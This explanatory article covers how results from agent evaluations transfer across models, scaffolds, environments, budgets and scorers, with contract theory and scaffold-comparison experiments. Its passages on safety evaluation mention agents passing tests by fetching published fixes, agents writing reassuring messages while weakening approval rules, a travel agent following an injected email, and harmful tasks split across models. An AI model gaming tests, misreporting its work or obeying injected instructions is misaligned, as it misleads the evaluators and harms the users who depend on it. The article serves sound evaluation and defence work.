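# Carrying evaluation results for foundation models over to agents: how to state, transfer and certify them

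## What an agent evaluation measures

A foundation model is an AI system that a developer trains once on a very large body of data and that other people then use for many different purposes. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in and produces text. An AI agent is a foundation model inside a program that lets it act. It can read files, run commands, look at the results and carry on until the job is done. The surrounding program is the scaffold, which many papers call the "harness".

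Developers, government institutes and customers run tests, called evaluations, on agents before releasing or installing them. They report the results as numbers, such as the share of tasks solved or the share of attempts that ended in an unsafe action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) explains that an evaluation of a plain chat model needs only a prompt, a response and some grading logic. An agent evaluation has many more parts, each of which can change the result, and the people who rely on that result often run the same model with different parts.

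### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as having no memory across calls and no ability to act on its own. The scaffold adds memory and the ability to act.

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent that repairs issues (reports of bugs or missing features) in one of its code repositories. A repository is the folder that holds a program's source files and their history. The scaffold gives the model a shell tool for running terminal commands and file tools for reading and editing. It stops the agent after 200 steps, where a step is one call to the model. As a safety requirement, the agent must never write outside its assigned repository.

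When an issue arrives reporting that the export function crashes on an empty table, the scaffold first builds the context, the text that the model will read, from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the issue itself. Real products add more. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the opening text in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, includes a permissions message, which lists any folders the agent may write to, and a note of the current working directory.

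The model then produces either a closing message or a request for a tool call, for instance to run the tests of the export module. The request is only text, so the scaffold has to parse it, check it against the permissions, and either run the command or refuse it and return an error. Any changes the command makes are to the environment, meaning the files, the other programs on the machine and any network within reach. The scaffold adds the command's output to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or the 200 steps run out.

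The context grows with every cycle, but a model can handle only so much text in one call, a limit called its context window. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the same models in three coding scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode compact the history automatically, but mini-SWE-agent does not, so an attempt there ends when the history outgrows the window. With one model, this ended 11 of the 45 attempts in a run. But compaction can lose instructions. If a summary at step 120 dropped the line about staying inside the repository, the company's agent would work through the remaining 80 steps without it.

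Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the cycle down formally. Slightly simplified, step *t* looks like this:

- Context: *cₜ* = Context(*g*, *o*, *μₜ*)
- Proposal: *yₜ* ~ *M*(· | *cₜ*)
- New state of the environment: *eₜ₊₁* ~ *T*(· | *eₜ*, *aₜ*)

Here *g* is the task, *o* the observations so far, *μₜ* the scaffold's own memory, *M* the model, and *T* the rule by which the environment changes. The sign "~" means that the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right. The proposal *yₜ* differs from the action *aₜ* because the scaffold executes what the model proposes, and one proposal can lead to several actions or none. The model receives only *cₜ*, which the scaffold has assembled, and has no direct access to the environment *eₜ*.

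### The parts of a result

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, defines the system under test as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*). The model *M* turns context into text and action requests. The harness *H* sets which actions exist, which ones the agent may take and what comes back to the model. The environment *E* is the world that the actions change, here a folder of office files.

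A score depends on two further things. One is the budget *B*, the steps, time or money that the agent may spend. The other is the scorer *G*, the rule that turns a finished attempt into a pass, a fail or a grade. The result is then a function of five arguments:

*R* = *f*(*M*, *H*, *E*, *B*, *G*)

The first four, with all their settings, make up the configuration. *H* covers the scaffold's version, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools and permissions, the sampling settings that control how random the model's output is, and any safeguards, meaning protections outside the model's weights.

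Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count budget enforcement as a function of the harness. It still makes sense to give the budget its own letter, because an evaluator can change it without changing any code, and its effect varies. Wiedmann and colleagues gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each of four scientific tasks. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it.

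It is easy to overlook how the environment affects what an evaluation measures. Liu and Han took their main tasks from public software projects and at first left the agents' web access on. In 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix. Among the attempts for which Liu and Han compared pass rates, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, against 71% of those that never used the network. Whether an attempt used the web depended on the agent's behavior, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the gap is not a clean estimate of how much web access raises the pass rate. But the pass rate from these runs partly measured the ability to find an answer online, and Liu and Han discarded all of them and turned off web access.

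The scorer for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, counts an issue as solved only if the failing tests now pass and the existing ones still do. Even a clear rule like this can give the wrong result. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task. The model failed the test as written, although in Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution. A scorer also needs rules for attempts that hit a limit or are lost to a technical fault. Liu and Han score an attempt that hits a limit like any other, usually as a failure, and exclude those lost to a technical fault from the count.

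For the company's coding agent, the five parts might look like this:

| Part | In the example | A change that could give a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version of a language model | The provider swaps in a newer version |
| Scaffold | System prompt, shell tool, file tools that refuse paths outside the repository, automatic compaction | The company adds a web-search tool |
| Environment | A copy of the repository on an isolated machine | The live machine, with other repositories beside it |
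| Budget | 200 steps per issue | 400 steps per issue |
| Scorer | The repository's own tests, and a before-and-after comparison of all files outside it | An engineer's judgement of the repair |

### One number, three readings

Published results often reduce all this to a model name, a benchmark name and a percentage. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people then read the same percentage in three incompatible ways.

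An agent's benchmark score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. For Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues, Zhang and colleagues cite scores of 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Someone who compares models across papers would take either score as a fact about the model, but there is no more reason to call one the model's score than the other.

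Someone who follows the field's progress takes the score as a measure of how much of the benchmark AI can now do. Anthropic, for example, writes that language models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. Better models surely account for much of that rise, but Liu and Han note that leaderboards mix scaffolds freely, so a rise in top scores can also reflect better scaffolds.

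The remaining reading treats the number as a fact about the agent. The evaluator observed that this model, in this scaffold and environment and with this budget, passed this share of the tasks under this scorer. Zhang and colleagues call this the only well-defined reading of the three, and that point holds even if one rejects their stronger claims about how much scaffolds matter. The other two readings also assume that a different scaffold would have given about the same number.

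That premise may sometimes be true. An evaluator can also run every model in the same scaffold, which gives a clean ranking for that scaffold only. The evidence on how much scaffolds change scores is mixed. Zhang and colleagues hold that on long tasks the choice of harness often shifts scores as much as the choice between leading models. Liu and Han, on their larger set of coding tasks, could bound most differences between scaffolds within 5 percentage points, with exceptions that depended on the model. The narrower reading is now explicit in some benchmarks. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models within a six-hour budget, attributes the differences it finds to the model together with its scaffold and settings.

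### Capability and safety

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries, while a safety evaluation tests whether it avoids harmful behaviour under stated conditions. For the coding agent, measuring the share of issues it repairs is a capability evaluation, and checking whether it stays inside the repository is a safety evaluation.

Bisconti and colleagues distinguish capability failures from safety failures. In a capability failure, the system cannot operate the environment. It calls the wrong tool, misreads a file or writes invalid content. In a safety failure, the system can operate the environment and uses that ability to create a risky state. They judge the files and ignore what the model says about them, because a model can write a reassuring message while weakening an approval rule.

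A poor scaffold makes an agent look less capable but safer than it is. If the file tool garbles long edits, for example, a coding agent repairs fewer issues, and its score understates the model's ability. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, budgets or further training. For the same reason, a capability score is usually closer to a lower bound on ability than to an upper bound. In a safety evaluation, the same broken tool reduces the number of unsafe changes, because an agent that cannot write files also cannot make unsafe changes to them. Bisconti and colleagues therefore report unsafe changes alongside performance on harmless tasks, and both were close to zero for one of their pairings of model and scaffold.

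If the coding agent completes a safety evaluation without writing outside the repository, the model may never have tried to, or the scaffold may have blocked it. In the example, the file tools refuse outside paths but the shell has no such check, so the clean record depends on a software check for the file tools and on the model's behaviour for the shell. Real products also have uneven protection. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Connecting one more tool can therefore open a route that the evaluation did not cover.

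### Points, intervals and equivalence

A percentage point is the unit for differences between percentages. An agent whose score rises from 50% to 55% has gained 5 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 10%.

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. A model's output varies from run to run. One model in mini-SWE-agent passed 82.7% of about 445 tasks, then 80.9% when Liu and Han ran it again with nothing changed. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. If the coding agent repairs 70 of 100 issues, a standard formula gives an interval from about 60% to 78%.

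An equivalence test can support the claim that two things are about the same. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test misses most differences. The tester fixes a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference fits inside it. With one Qwen model, Liu and Han found Claude Code 1.4 points behind mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval (the usual choice for this test) from −3.7 to +1.0, which fits within a margin of 5 points. With another Qwen model, Claude Code led OpenCode by 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +6.1. Because this interval includes zero and extends past 5, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. Strictly, Liu and Han broke the rule about fixing the margin in advance, because they tightened it from 10 points to 5 after the runs on that task set.

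Intervals of this kind account for chance variation within a fixed set-up. The interval around the coding agent's 70% does not allow for a new model version, an extra tool or the next release of the scaffold. Popular coding scaffolds ship more than two releases a day, according to a count by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. The company using the agent therefore has to work out how to state the result so that a reader can see what produced it, when the result transfers to a configuration that nobody has tested, and how to certify that the result holds for the agent now working in its repository.

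## When a result can be carried from one configuration to another

Suppose the company has tested its coding agent on an isolated copy of the repository and now wants to run it on the live machine, a configuration nobody has tested. The old result still applies if the conditions it depends on also hold there, so the company first needs to identify those conditions.

Makers of cars and aircraft have long had a similar problem with the parts they buy. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) describes how these industries began to buy entire subsystems from suppliers in the 1980s and then discovered errors late, when the subsystems were put together.

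### Assume-guarantee contracts

Their answer is the assume-guarantee contract. This is a technical specification, not a legal document. It records what must be true of a part's surroundings and what the part guarantees in return. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply the idea to AI agents and write a contract as a triple:

*C* = (*V*, *A*, *G*)

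*V* is the set of variables the contract is about, and a behaviour is one complete history of their values. The assumptions *A* are the behaviours that the part's surroundings must stay within. The guarantees *G* are the behaviours that the part stays within if its surroundings stay within *A*.

For example, the file tool in the coding agent's scaffold refuses any path outside the repository. *V* contains the path the agent requests and the file that changes on disk. *G* contains the behaviours in which the tool changes no file outside the repository. But a repository can contain symbolic links, which redirect to files elsewhere, so a path that appears to be inside the repository can lead out of it. *A* therefore contains only the behaviours in which no requested path runs through such a link.

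Let *M* be the set of behaviours that the part can produce. The part satisfies its contract when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

which means that every behaviour of the part that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantee. To rely on the guarantee inside a system, an engineer needs one more condition, *E* ⊆ *A*, where *E* is the set of behaviours that the rest of the system allows. Any behaviour of the whole system then lies in both *M* and *E*, so it lies in *M* and *A*, and therefore in *G*.

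The supplier of a part can check the condition *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G* once, because it concerns only the part. The condition *E* ⊆ *A* concerns the new surroundings, so someone has to check it again for each configuration. In a repository full of links, the file tool still satisfies its contract, which covers only behaviours inside *A*, but the company can't use the guarantee there.

Benveniste and colleagues also separate the variables that a part controls from those that its surroundings control. A supplier can give guarantees only about the variables the part controls and can only make assumptions about the rest. For example, the developer of a scaffold can guarantee which commands the scaffold will run, but can only make assumptions about the web pages the agent will read.

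The same sets show when a new version of a part can replace an old one. It must work under every condition the old one did, with a guarantee at least as strong (*A*ₙₑw ⊇ *A*ₒₗd and *G*ₙₑw ⊆ *G*ₒₗd). A file tool that follows each link to its real destination before checking the path needs fewer assumptions than the old tool, so the company can swap it in and keep the old guarantee. A faster tool that skips the check when the agent edits many files at once has a weaker guarantee, so the old result no longer applies.

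In *Pacti*, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) describe the reverse calculation, called the quotient. It starts from the requirement on the whole system and the contract of one part, and yields the least demanding contract that the missing part has to meet. If the company will not assume anything about what the model will propose, the scaffold itself has to block every outside write that the model could request.

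### Parts developed for an unknown system

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which product it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and covers it in a separate clause of part 10 (ISO, 2012). The supplier assumes a plausible context, writes down the requirements the part would have there, and develops the part to meet them.

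The system integrator, who builds the part into a product, then has to check those assumptions. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption about how the company's chips are used. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a certification company's overview, lists the documents that come with such an element. They include assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, assumptions about the environment, such as interfaces and electrical characteristics, and a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test the element.

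A foundation model is in a similar position. Its developer runs safety evaluations before knowing which agents the model will run in, and the company that builds the agent becomes the integrator. If the developer tested the model without network access and with a person approving each command, the company has to check that both conditions hold in its own set-up. If either does not, the result is unproven for that set-up.

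The company can only check conditions that the developer wrote down. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) write that suppliers and their customers repeatedly have to redo work because the conditions of use were not fully described. For example, a description may leave out interference through shared resources. Two coding agents in one repository can likewise overwrite each other's changes, which tests with one agent at a time will never show.

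### Reweighting a failure rate

A contract of this kind classifies each behaviour as allowed or forbidden. A claim such as "The agent repairs 70% of issues" differs because no single run makes it true or false. *Hypercontracts* extends the theory to such properties of whole sets of behaviours, called hyperproperties. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that contracts for learned components should allow for probabilities. But the study of cause and effect provides a more direct tool for inferring a rate in one setting from a measurement in another.

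Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call the problem transportability. They ask when a researcher can compute an effect in a new population from an experiment in an old one, plus some observations of the new one. In the simplest case the two populations differ only in their mix of some category *z*, such as age group, and the answer is a reweighted average:

*P*\*(failure) = Σ *P*(failure | *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

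The star marks the new setting. The failure rates for each category come from the old experiment, and the shares of the categories come from the new population.

Suppose an engineer sorts the coding agent's issues into short and long tasks before the agent starts. In the test, the agent fails on 20% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. Short tasks make up 80% of the test set but 30% of the company's backlog.

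- Test: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%
- Deployment: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%

The agent is the same in both lines. The company should expect the agent to fail on nearly half of its issues, although the reported failure rate was 28%.

This calculation depends on the failure rate within each category staying the same. If the long issues in the company's repository lack automated tests and the long issues in the benchmark had them, 60% may be too low, and the company should split the categories further. The test must also have covered every category, since no weighting can produce a failure rate for a programming language that the benchmark left out. Finally, the engineer has to sort the tasks before the agent attempts them. Categories based on the number of steps the agent took would depend on its behaviour, and the company would need new runs to learn how many tasks fall into each.

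Pearl and Bareinboim check such conditions with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a marker points at every variable whose mechanism differs between the two settings. If the only marker points at the task mix, reweighting by task type works. A new scaffold changes how the agent goes about each task, so a marker points at failure, and reweighting the tasks cannot correct for that difference.

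Suppose the company's new scaffold has no compaction, so long attempts run out of context more often. The failure rate stays at 20% on short tasks but rises to 80% on long ones. The true rate in deployment is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%, but the reweighted estimate is still 48%. The company could not detect this error from the old data.

Published scores show how large such errors can be. Zhang and colleagues' paper on disclosing the harness cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. Reweighting would have predicted no change, since the tasks were the same. A fixed correction would not have worked either, because GPT-5 also lost 34 points, from 46% to 12%, but o4-mini lost nearly 48.

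Part of a result can sometimes carry over to a new scaffold. If the company can show from the code that the two scaffolds behave identically until the context reaches the compaction limit, and short tasks never reach it, the 20% still holds and only the long tasks need new runs. Test scores alone can't establish this, because it depends on how the scaffolds work.

### What one success or one violation settles

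Some claims don't need a rate. The claim that a model can repair a certain issue means that it does so in at least one configuration, so one genuine repair proves it, however badly the model does in other scaffolds. The claim that an agent never writes outside its repository covers every run in the valid context (the configurations and uses for which the evidence is supposed to hold), so a single outside write in any of those runs refutes it.

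| Claim | What one run can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can repair this issue in some scaffold | A repair proves it | Failed attempts don't refute it |
| The model cannot repair this issue in any scaffold | A repair refutes it | Failed attempts don't prove it |
| The agent never writes outside the repository | An outside write refutes it | Clean runs don't prove it |
| The agent writes outside in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | Nothing, in either direction | Only a count over many runs is evidence |

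The leaderboard scores show that a model's failure on a task in one scaffold is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of the tasks in the general-purpose scaffold and 68% in SWE-Agent, so it solved at least 34% of the tasks only in SWE-Agent. Chance may explain some of these, but anyone who had seen only the general-purpose results would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't solve any of them. So a developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill must first try to elicit that skill.

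The rule that one success is enough has two limits. First, the success must be real. Liu and Han's runs with web access showed that an agent can pass by fetching the published fix. Second, one success proves only that the model can do the task. Before the company hands over its backlog, it wants to know whether the model will repair most of the issues. That is a question about the success rate in one configuration, and such a rate carries over no better than the 28% did.

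An agent that writes outside its repository in 1% of runs still has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent test runs without a violation, so clean runs are weaker evidence than they look. Even a very large number of clean runs is evidence only about the configuration that produced them.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts passes a safety test, as Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A person with a harmful goal can split the task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking pieces to a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but plainly harmful pieces to a weaker model that rarely refuses. The first model passes its safety test because it refuses, and the second because it isn't capable enough to complete the whole task, but a person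 using both can complete it.

In contract theory, Benveniste and colleagues prove that if two parts satisfy their contracts, their combination satisfies the combined contract, whose guarantee is *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂. To conclude that the combination is safe, one must also show that this guarantee implies the requirement on the whole system, under assumptions that actually hold. In Jones and colleagues' example, the combined guarantee does not imply that requirement, because each guarantee concerns what one model will produce when asked for the whole task.

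Tools can combine in the same way. If the company gives its agent both a file-reading tool and a web-search tool, the agent can read a password in the repository and put it into a search query. Neither tool can leak the password alone, so testing each one separately would not find the problem.

One part's assumption can also depend on another part's guarantee. This helps when the dependence runs in one direction, because the integrator has fewer assumptions left to check, but it is a problem when the dependence is circular. Incer and colleagues' software will not combine two parts if each drives the other's inputs and both sets of assumptions depend on those inputs.

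A coding agent can contain this circle. Suppose the model's contract is to stay inside the repository and copy the instruction to do so into every summary, provided that the instruction is in its context throughout the run. The scaffold's contract is to keep the instruction in the context, provided that every summary contains it. Now suppose the model drops the instruction from one summary, so the next context lacks it and the agent writes to another folder. Neither part has broken its contract, because each contract applies only if its assumptions hold for the whole run, and in this run neither set does. The company can break the circle by having the scaffold reinsert the instruction after each compaction, whatever the summary contains.

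### How small risks add up over a run

An agent takes many steps, so a risk that looks negligible at each step may not be negligible over a run. If each step has a probability *p* of a violation, and the steps are independent of one another, the probability of at least one violation in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and the coding agent's 200 steps, this comes to about 18%. If the company doubles the budget to 400 steps and the agent uses them all, the figure rises to about 33%. A safety result therefore depends on the budget, even when nothing else in the configuration changes.

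In practice, an agent's steps are rarely independent, because each one builds on the context left by earlier steps. Suppose each run has 200 steps and 99 runs in 100 are harmless, but in the remaining one the agent misunderstands its task at the start and then violates the rule at 10% of its steps. The average rate per step is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of runs contain a violation, and those runs contain 20 on average. For 200-step runs with this average rate, the share of runs with a violation cannot exceed 20%, and it reaches 20% only if no run has more than one violation.

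Dependence can also make a violation more likely than a short test suggests. If a compaction at step 120 drops the safety instruction and the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% per step, a full run has about a 41% chance of a violation. A tester who stopped every run at 100 steps would measure only the 0.1% rate, apply the formula and report 18%. The evaluator should record violations per run as well as per step, and should run tests for as long as real runs will last.

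### Who can check the assumptions

A data sheet for an electronic part can list a temperature range and an input voltage, both of which an engineer can measure, but nobody can list all the texts that might enter a language model's context. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* raises a similar difficulty about ISO 26262. It argues that the standard's approach may suit simple systems in a defined context, but that complex systems in an open context fail because of invalid assumptions, some of them unstated. Zheng and colleagues propose assumptions such as limits on how far inputs may drift from those the developer expected. It's hard to see how an integrator would check such a limit for emails a language model hasn't yet received.

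This is a serious objection to a contract whose assumptions are about the model's inputs, but a contract's assumptions can be about something else. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) assumes nothing about the agent. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. With every tool call, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the call follows the agreed rules, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

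In the main example, an agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the designated consulate. The agent then receives an email asking it to send the passport to a different address, and it tries to comply. The Airlock blocks the call because no valid proof exists, without having to detect the attack or interpret the email.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold throughout a run even if the agent is malicious. The proof rests on assumptions about the proof checker, the Airlock's software and isolation, and the accuracy of the tool descriptions. Engineers can check these assumptions once and reuse the result for every agent that runs under the same conditions. This safety result therefore still holds if the travel company changes its model, which is a much stronger form of transfer than any test of the model could give.

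The reply works for rules about actions that the scaffold can detect and block, such as payments, recipients and file paths, but many requirements aren't of this kind. The coding agent might stay inside its repository and write a repair with a security hole, and a check on file paths wouldn't detect it. Similarly, the claim that a model refuses to help with a harmful project covers its responses to texts that nobody can list, so the objection still applies, and only tests can provide evidence. Blocking bad actions also doesn't make an agent better at its job, since the company's agent could satisfy every rule by doing nothing.

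An agent can follow an enforceable rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent may issue refunds only within an authorised limit, and its contract assumes that a separate service supplies valid authorisation information. If that service supplies a limit that is too high, the agent can pay out too much without violating its contract. Xiao and colleagues classify this as a failed assumption about the environment rather than a breach of contract, and their software makes the same distinction while the agent runs. This helps locate the fault, but the business issuing the refunds still loses the money.

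Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who study how engineers write requirements for software, separate two things that are easy to confuse here. A requirement *R* describes what people want to be true in the world. A specification *S* describes how the machine behaves at the boundary where it meets the world. To get from one to the other, an engineer needs knowledge *K* about the world itself:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

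The sign "⊢" means that *R* follows logically from *K* and *S* together. In the travel example, the family wants a suitable hotel. The Airlock enforces a narrower condition, that the agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, produced by a model and prompt that both parties chose in advance. The requirement follows only if those ratings reflect how well a hotel suits the family. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix an agreement that sets the wrong condition.

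For the coding agent, *R* is that its work changes nothing outside the assigned repository. *S* might be that the scaffold blocks every outside write the agent attempts, whether through the file tools or the shell. On the isolated test machine, *R* follows from *S* because nothing else runs there. On the live machine, another program may run the repository's build script every night with permission to write anywhere. The agent can edit that script without leaving the repository, and that night the script changes files in a neighbouring folder. *S* still holds, because the scaffold blocked every outside write the agent attempted, as it did in the test, but *K* doesn't. The company has to inspect the live machine to find this out, because another test of the model would not show it.

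## Experiments on capability: one model in several scaffolds

To find out how much the scaffold affects a capability score, researchers run the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Several groups did this in 2026. Some concluded that the scaffold can matter more than the model, and others that it changes little apart from the cost.

### Model, scaffold, interaction and rerun

Suppose the company tries two models on its backlog, each in two scaffolds, and records the percentage of issues repaired:

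| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write each score in such a grid as a sum:

score = *μ* + *α*(model) + *β*(scaffold) + *γ*(model, scaffold) + *ε*

Here *μ* is the average of the whole grid. The model's main effect *α* is the model's average minus *μ*, and the scaffold's main effect *β* is the scaffold's average minus *μ*. The interaction effect *γ* is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting *μ*, *α* and *β*. The last term, *ε*, is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average, and it is the term that changes in a rerun, when someone tests the same configuration again on the same tasks.

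Every average in the company's grid is 55, so both main effects are zero. The interaction is −5 for model A in scaffold 1 and +5 in scaffold 2, and the reverse for model B. Switching scaffolds changes each model's score by 10 points and reverses their ranking, but anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that neither choice matters. If the company chose B after testing both models in scaffold 1, then deployed it in scaffold 2, it would have picked the worse model.

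If model B had scored 65 and 75 instead, scaffold 2 would add 10 points to each model's score and the interaction would be zero. The company could then measure the gain on one model and add it to the other's score. A scaffold correction carries over between models only if the interaction is small.

When every model runs equally often in every scaffold, the total variance of the scores divides exactly into shares for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the reruns. One run per pair is not enough to separate the interaction from chance.

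Some studies instead report a ratio, which is the variance across scaffolds, averaged over models, divided by the variance across models, averaged over scaffolds. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction enters both averages. In the company's grid both are 25, so the ratio is 1 even though neither the model nor the scaffold has a main effect. A ratio above 1 means that the scaffold's main effect is larger than the model's, but it doesn't show how large the interaction is.

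### The case for large effects

In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model when leading models of similar ability work on long tasks. They reason that an agent recovers from a mistake only if the scaffold reports it, keeps the report in the context and allows another attempt. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot respond to an error message it does not receive.

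They first compare public scores. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models differ by at most 4.9 points in the standard SEAL scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scores 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in its developer's own scaffold. They also cite the losses of 34 to nearly 48 points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. But, as they acknowledge, different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so public scores can't show which component made the difference.

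Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a grid of their own, with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each pair had two runs and a limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and neither retries failed tool calls nor checks the work. The improved one compresses the history, retries, and returns clearer error messages. The full one also checks every step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state. These are the average pass rates in percent:

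| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The ratio of scaffold variance to model variance is 7.8. The scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in these nine averages, the model for 3%, and their interaction and residual chance together for 9%.

The scaffold effect is clear in every row, but the evidence about rankings is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order of the models reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The two runs of each model with each scaffold never differ by more than one point. This is surprisingly close, since the reruns in the next experiment suggest gaps of 2 or 3 points on 100 tasks.

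The ratio of 7.8 also reflects how Zhang and colleagues set up the grid. They chose the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard lay between 44.6 and 45.4, and they designed the scaffolds to differ, so most of the variance has to come from the scaffolds. The grid supports their claim, which is only that scaffold variance can dominate under controlled conditions, not that the ratio holds generally.

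### Reruns as the yardstick

Liu and Han instead tested whether swapping the scaffold changes a result more than rerunning the same one. This comparison doesn't depend on how far apart the models are. They ran seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, in unmodified versions of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the larger set of about 445 tasks.

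On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome between pass and fail for a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, but changing the model changed 26%. The files that the agents edited show the same pattern. The overlap between the files edited in two runs, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.80 in the same scaffold, 0.79 in different scaffolds, and 0.74 with different models.

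A scaffold could still have tasks that it alone can solve. Liu and Han tested this with the two Qwen models, using tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in each of two runs. The same scaffold solved the task both times in 5 of these 12 cases, and a different one did in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases.

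On the larger set, comparing the three scaffolds pairwise on each of the four models gives twelve differences. For eight of them, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The other four are all between OpenCode and another scaffold on a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

Two exceptions stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trails the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is the cap on the length of a single response. When a response hits the cap, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. The cap ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han then reran the 73 tasks where the cap had ended an attempt, twice with the original cap and twice with a higher one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher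 cap, which fits the explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

The other exception goes the opposite way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead is 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, the same two scaffolds are less than 2 points apart with the same model. The 14-point lead is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true difference.

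Cost varied more. Providers charge for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes (41 of 90 attempts against 36). But sending less per step doesn't always make a scaffold cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code 104. Each step sends the growing history again, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs differed by less than 10%.

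### Broader comparisons

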